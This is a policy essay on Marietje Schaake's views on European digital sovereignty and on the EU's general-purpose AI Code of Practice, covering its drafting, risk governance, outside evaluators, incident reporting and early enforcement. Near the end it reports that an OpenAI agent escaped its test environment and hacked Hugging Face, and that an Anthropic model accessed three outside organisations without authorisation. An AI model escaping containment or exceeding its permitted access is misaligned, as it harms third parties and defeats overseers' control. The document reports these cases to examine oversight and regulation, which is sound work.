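Zingales attacked the precautionary principle. He said that nobody knows the effects of a new vaccine over thirty years, or would wait that long to find out. He prefers the American system, in which companies may introduce a product but are liable for the harm it does, and he blamed precaution for Europe's weaker innovation. Schaake replied that the public should decide which risks to accept, whereas technology companies now make that decision by releasing their products. She was willing to use liability too, but pointed out that it also depends on public rules about who is responsible for what.

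She told Carducci that digital platforms exist thanks to rules that limit their liability, so Silicon Valley owes a lot to regulation. But those rules helped the companies grow by relieving them of responsibility, which is the opposite of what she now proposes.

Passchier, who supports European regulation, raised a more practical difficulty at the hearing. Large companies can afford endless litigation, while a start-up may have to hire lawyers and compliance officers before it starts any technical work. Stikker answered that the effect depends on the rule. If the law requires systems to work together and use open standards, customers can switch suppliers and new companies can enter the market. Stikker's answer is a better defence of regulation than Schaake's examples of industries that innovated under rules, because it explains how a particular rule would help. Schaake told FARSIGHT that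 "we will pay a price" for European independence.

### Whether Europe has the time and money

Many Europeans think it is too late to replace American suppliers. In her Senate paper, Schaake called this belief a major obstacle and wrote that one can only conclude that something has failed after seriously trying it. That is a fair answer to fatalism, but it does not show that the attempt would be worth the cost, which a group of Eurostack's supporters estimated in 2025 at about €300 billion over ten years. France and Germany launched an earlier attempt, the cloud project Gaia-X, in 2020, but it admitted the large American providers as members and never produced a rival to them.

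Senator Van Gasteren asked whether the problem might pass, since America could have a different government in four years while a European plan might take ten or twenty. Schaake answered that hope is not a strategy. She said that some of Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley want to replace elected government with something run like a company, and that these ideas would outlast him.

Schaake argues that Europe loses much of its talent to the United States, where capital is easier to find. EU governments have discussed a common capital market for twenty years, and even European pension funds invest heavily in American technology companies. She has also suggested that Europe could benefit if the AI investment boom collapsed. In Angelini's summary, her plan for that case is to replace 27 national strategies with specialised clusters linking universities, start-ups and investors. A collapse would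 make talent and equipment cheaper, but it could frighten off the investors her plan depends on.

### What Europe would use instead of American models

Schaake asks Europe to depend less on American technology, but she has not proposed refusing American AI models altogether. She cites DeepSeek as evidence that Europe has other options. She suspects that companies delay European launches as a threat, and says the law gives them certainty by spelling out their obligations.

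DeepSeek also helps her case because it publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), so a European organisation can run a copy on its own servers. The developer cannot withdraw that copy, and the data need not pass through an American company. But the organisation still relies on a foreign developer for the next version and on imported chips to run the model.

The hardest case for her is a model that its developer does not release at all. Europe could neither buy nor download Claude Mythos Preview, for example. In *Europe 2031*, Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026) warn that unless Europe starts on the most ambitious political agenda in its post-war history, it will end up on the sidelines, facing risks it cannot cover and with social security it cannot afford. They share Schaake's urgency, but their warning exposes a gap in her idea of sovereignty as ownership,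 control and freedom from outside coercion. Europe could own every layer of a weaker system and still be exposed to whoever has the stronger one.

### Public control in the wrong hands

Zingales also worried that giving governments more power over technology could let officials gain access to the companies' data, and that an elected majority might ban unpopular opinions, such as support for a free Palestine. Schaake replied that companies already decide what people may say about Gaza, under terms they can change at any time. She added that regulation does not necessarily strengthen the state, since data protection law also shields people from abuse by their governments.

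Her reply works for rules that bind everyone, but less well for a public stack that carries payments and medical records. Schaake told FARSIGHT that far-right parties are among the biggest in several EU countries, including the Netherlands. A government she considers hostile to democratic values could inherit the infrastructure she wants to build. Iris van Meer, another reader of *De machtscode*, asked why people should trust Europe more than America or China.

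To reduce this risk, Stikker proposed to the senators that foundations or associations could hold the core technology in common, as they did with many services in the 1950s, and companies could build on top of it. A new government would then have no ministry department through which to take over the system, although it could still try to change the law.

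## The UN report and the EU Code of Practice she helped to write

Schaake also helped write two official texts on AI policy, a UN report and the EU Code of Practice. Both had other authors, so neither is a statement of her own views.

### The UN advisory body

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened 39 experts from 33 countries for a year to advise on the international governance of AI, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Schaake sat on the body's executive committee. In March 2024, Schaake (2024) told Project Syndicate that the UN had "a vital role to play" and that technology policy too often overlooks people in the Global South. She also said that rivalry between the United States and China, and between democracies and autocracies, was shaping how governments approached AI. At the end of 2023, she had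 written a *Foreign Affairs* essay that OODA Loop excerpted as *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation*.

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network to build skills and capacity
- a global fund
- a framework for training data
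- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The group considered proposing an international AI agency but decided against it for now. It added that more acute risks might later justify bodies with powers to monitor and enforce. The report represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

The UN has carried out the first recommendation and most of the second. A panel of 40 experts produced a preliminary report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva in July 2026. The next session is in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026), so the dialogue is meeting less often than the advisers wanted. More than 20 countries have nominated centres for the capacity network (Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). Guterres has asked for $3 billion for the fund (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026).

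In November 2026 Guterres went further and urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). This proposal is closer to the stronger powers his advisers had left for later.

### How thirteen experts drafted the Code

The EU's Code of Practice has more practical weight than the UN report because companies can use it to show that they comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Legislators added such codes to the Act late in the negotiations. The idea apparently came from a November 2023 paper in which Italy, France and Germany opposed "un-tested norms" for the models behind chatbots and proposed "mandatory self-regulation". That origin was awkward for Schaake, who distrusts self-regulation.

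The AI Office then had 13 independent experts draft the code, whereas companies or their associations write the comparable codes under EU privacy law. Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the work on copyright, knows of no other EU instrument outside legislation that experts have drafted in this way.

They had little time, because the Act required the code to be finished by 2 May 2025, nine months after the law entered into force. The AI Office received 427 submissions in a first consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in late September 2024. The Office set up four working groups on transparency and copyright, identifying systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal risk management and governance. Schaake chaired the last group.

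The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and took comments after each. The second draft was 66 pages long, up from 36 for the first, and added performance indicators. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators and contained 16 commitments on systemic risk. The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, has ten, and combines the work of the three groups on systemic risk in a single Safety and Security chapter.

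The chairs were unpaid. They moderated the discussions, condensed the comments and wrote the text, with legal advice from the AI Office. Unlike European standards bodies, they did not have to reach a consensus, and Peukert writes that they adopted rules over the objections of participants.

The companies that would have to follow the rules had better access than anyone else. Chairs met them in special workshops, while other participants had four plenary sessions in which only a few people could speak. Anyone could ask a chair for a separate meeting, but the chairs could refuse.

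### Who in the company answers for risk

The commitment closest to the remit of Schaake's group concerns responsibility inside the company. Under the final text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs can comply by assigning four jobs:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- The executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates and lead the response to serious incidents.
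- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and has no responsibility for research or products.
- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether these arrangements are adequate.

The most important rule separates the second and third jobs, so a head of research who wants to release a model cannot also be the executive who monitors its risks. The board must also ensure that the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without their own computing power, they would have to ask the research department for the means to test its model.

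These rules would have only partly addressed the OpenAI crisis of November 2023. The Code requires a company to explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, so someone outside the company would have a record to examine, but the rules do not protect a board from pressure by investors and employees.

The company still defines its own levels of risk and decides whether a new model stays within them. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release and does not have to approve it. The public sees at most a summary, which the company must publish only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

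Protection for staff who speak up became weaker during the drafting. The third draft contained a separate commitment against retaliation, but in the final chapter, not retaliating is only one of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture". That example covers dismissal, demotion, legal action and bad evaluations, but a company could point to others on the list instead, such as anonymous staff surveys. EU whistleblower law also applies, but the chairs considered it insufficient and asked the AI Office for a dedicated reporting channel, which the Commission has since opened.

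### Outside assessment

At least one industry submission asked that the Code encourage outside assessment without requiring it. The third draft had included a separate commitment on independent external assessors. The final text keeps the requirement but moves it to an appendix on testing models. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports earlier talk of removing the requirement and calls the final version mandatory.

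The Code's requirement to use outside evaluators has two exceptions, so "mandatory" is slightly too strong. A company needs no outside evaluators if its model is as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain itself to the AI Office. The second exception could matter a lot, since few organisations can test the most advanced models and a company has little reason to search hard.

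The Code requires evaluators to be financially independent of the company. They should normally have at least 20 business days for their tests and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. These rules make it harder to show inspectors a harmless version of the product, as Uber did with Greyball. They also largely meet Schaake's demand that outsiders be able to probe AI systems, although the evaluators must keep commercial secrets.

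### One incident from discovery to final report

If a model causes serious harm, the company must report to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
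| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a Belgian hospital's network and copies patient records. On 1 March, the company that made the underlying model learns of the model's role. This is a cybersecurity breach, so the company must file its first report by 6 March. The report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them, what the company has done and what it recommends the authorities do. The root cause analysis can come later.

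Inside the company, the executive in charge of the product leads the response, the chief risk officer monitors it, and the board committee oversees them both. If the attack undermines the company's reasons for judging the model's risks acceptable, the company must repeat the full risk assessment, normally with outside evaluators. An engineer who thinks the company is hiding the cause can tell the authorities, and the company should not punish them for it.

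The company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If the company resolves it on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

The deadlines start only once the company notices the incident and connects it to its model, so they do not help if the company is slow to do either. The Code tries to reduce this problem by making companies follow media and police reports and tell users how to report incidents.

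### What the text can show about her views

Nobody outside the process can tell which of these rules Schaake proposed, accepted or opposed. Three groups contributed to the chapter, and every chair signed a confidentiality declaration. Until 10 July 2030, the chairs need written permission from the AI Office to disclose details of the drafting.

It would be a mistake to read the chapter as Schaake's own view, because its list of risks does not match her priorities. Every company that signs must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power, the subject of her book, appears only among the further examples that a company should consider. In her own writing, Schaake is more worried about corporate power than about runaway models.

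The chairs and vice-chairs' joint statement, published with the chapter and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, is better evidence because it gave the Commission their own opinion. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world but acknowledged difficult trade-offs. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules on systemic risk, and warned that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They also wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, better pay for technical experts and a team to follow developments at the frontier. The request for staff is consistent with Schaake's complaints about weak enforcement of privacy law, though it is the group's position and not hers alone.

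### Whether the process met her own standard

Schaake wants elected institutions to set the rules for technology companies, and she wants citizens to be able to see how they do it. The Code can be criticized on both counts. Thirteen unelected people wrote it, most of them affiliated with institutions outside the EU, and the companies concerned had privileged access to them.

Peukert defends that access by pointing out that the Act invites providers to "participate" in drafting a code and gives everyone else a supporting role. Providers are also the only ones who must follow the rules, and Peukert argues that they know best how the technology works. Schaake rejected this last argument when Eric Schmidt used it to claim that companies should lead.

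His stronger argument is that Parliament and the member states had already passed the law, and the Code only describes one way to comply with it. The chairs consulted members of the European Parliament in every round. The Code also had no legal effect until the AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states sit, judged it adequate on 1 August 2025. The leading parliamentarians on the file complained of "intense lobbying" but concluded that the compromise "retains core protections".

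Yet Peukert concedes that nobody held a formal vote and that no single actor controlled the drafting, signing and approval, so it is unclear who must answer for the result. He also concedes that member states could hardly keep up with the pace. He thinks the official approval was close to a formality, because the text of 10 July already reflected what the companies and the Commission would accept.

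The process was still more democratic than self-regulation. The companies could object, but they did not write the text, and the Commission could have imposed its own rules if the Code had failed. The secrecy is harder to defend, because the public could read the three drafts but does not know which passages changed in response to what companies said in their workshops. Schaake criticises government contractors who invoke this kind of secrecy. The EU expects a review of the Code at least every two years, so it should have gone through two by the time the chairs may speak freely.

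### Signatories and enforcement

Twenty-six companies signed the Code early, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta can expect more questions from the AI Office than the signatories do.

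The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed other parts of it. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of 'substantive enforcement'") that rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. None of the changes 高 describes affects the duties of general-purpose model providers, and the AI Office's powers over those providers began on schedule on 2 August 2026.

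Since that date the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office's evaluation unit started with 36 staff, about a third of the number the chairs had wanted for the safety unit, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

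The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received them. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). No fine or recall has been reported so far.

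Two incidents in the summer of 2026 seriously tested the new powers for the first time. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. The two companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

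Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these cases. Its duties begin when a provider places a model on the European market, and a company may test a model long before that. Both companies signed the Code, whose reporting commitment covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development. But the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act, so a narrow reading of the law would leave it little power over accidents before a model's release.
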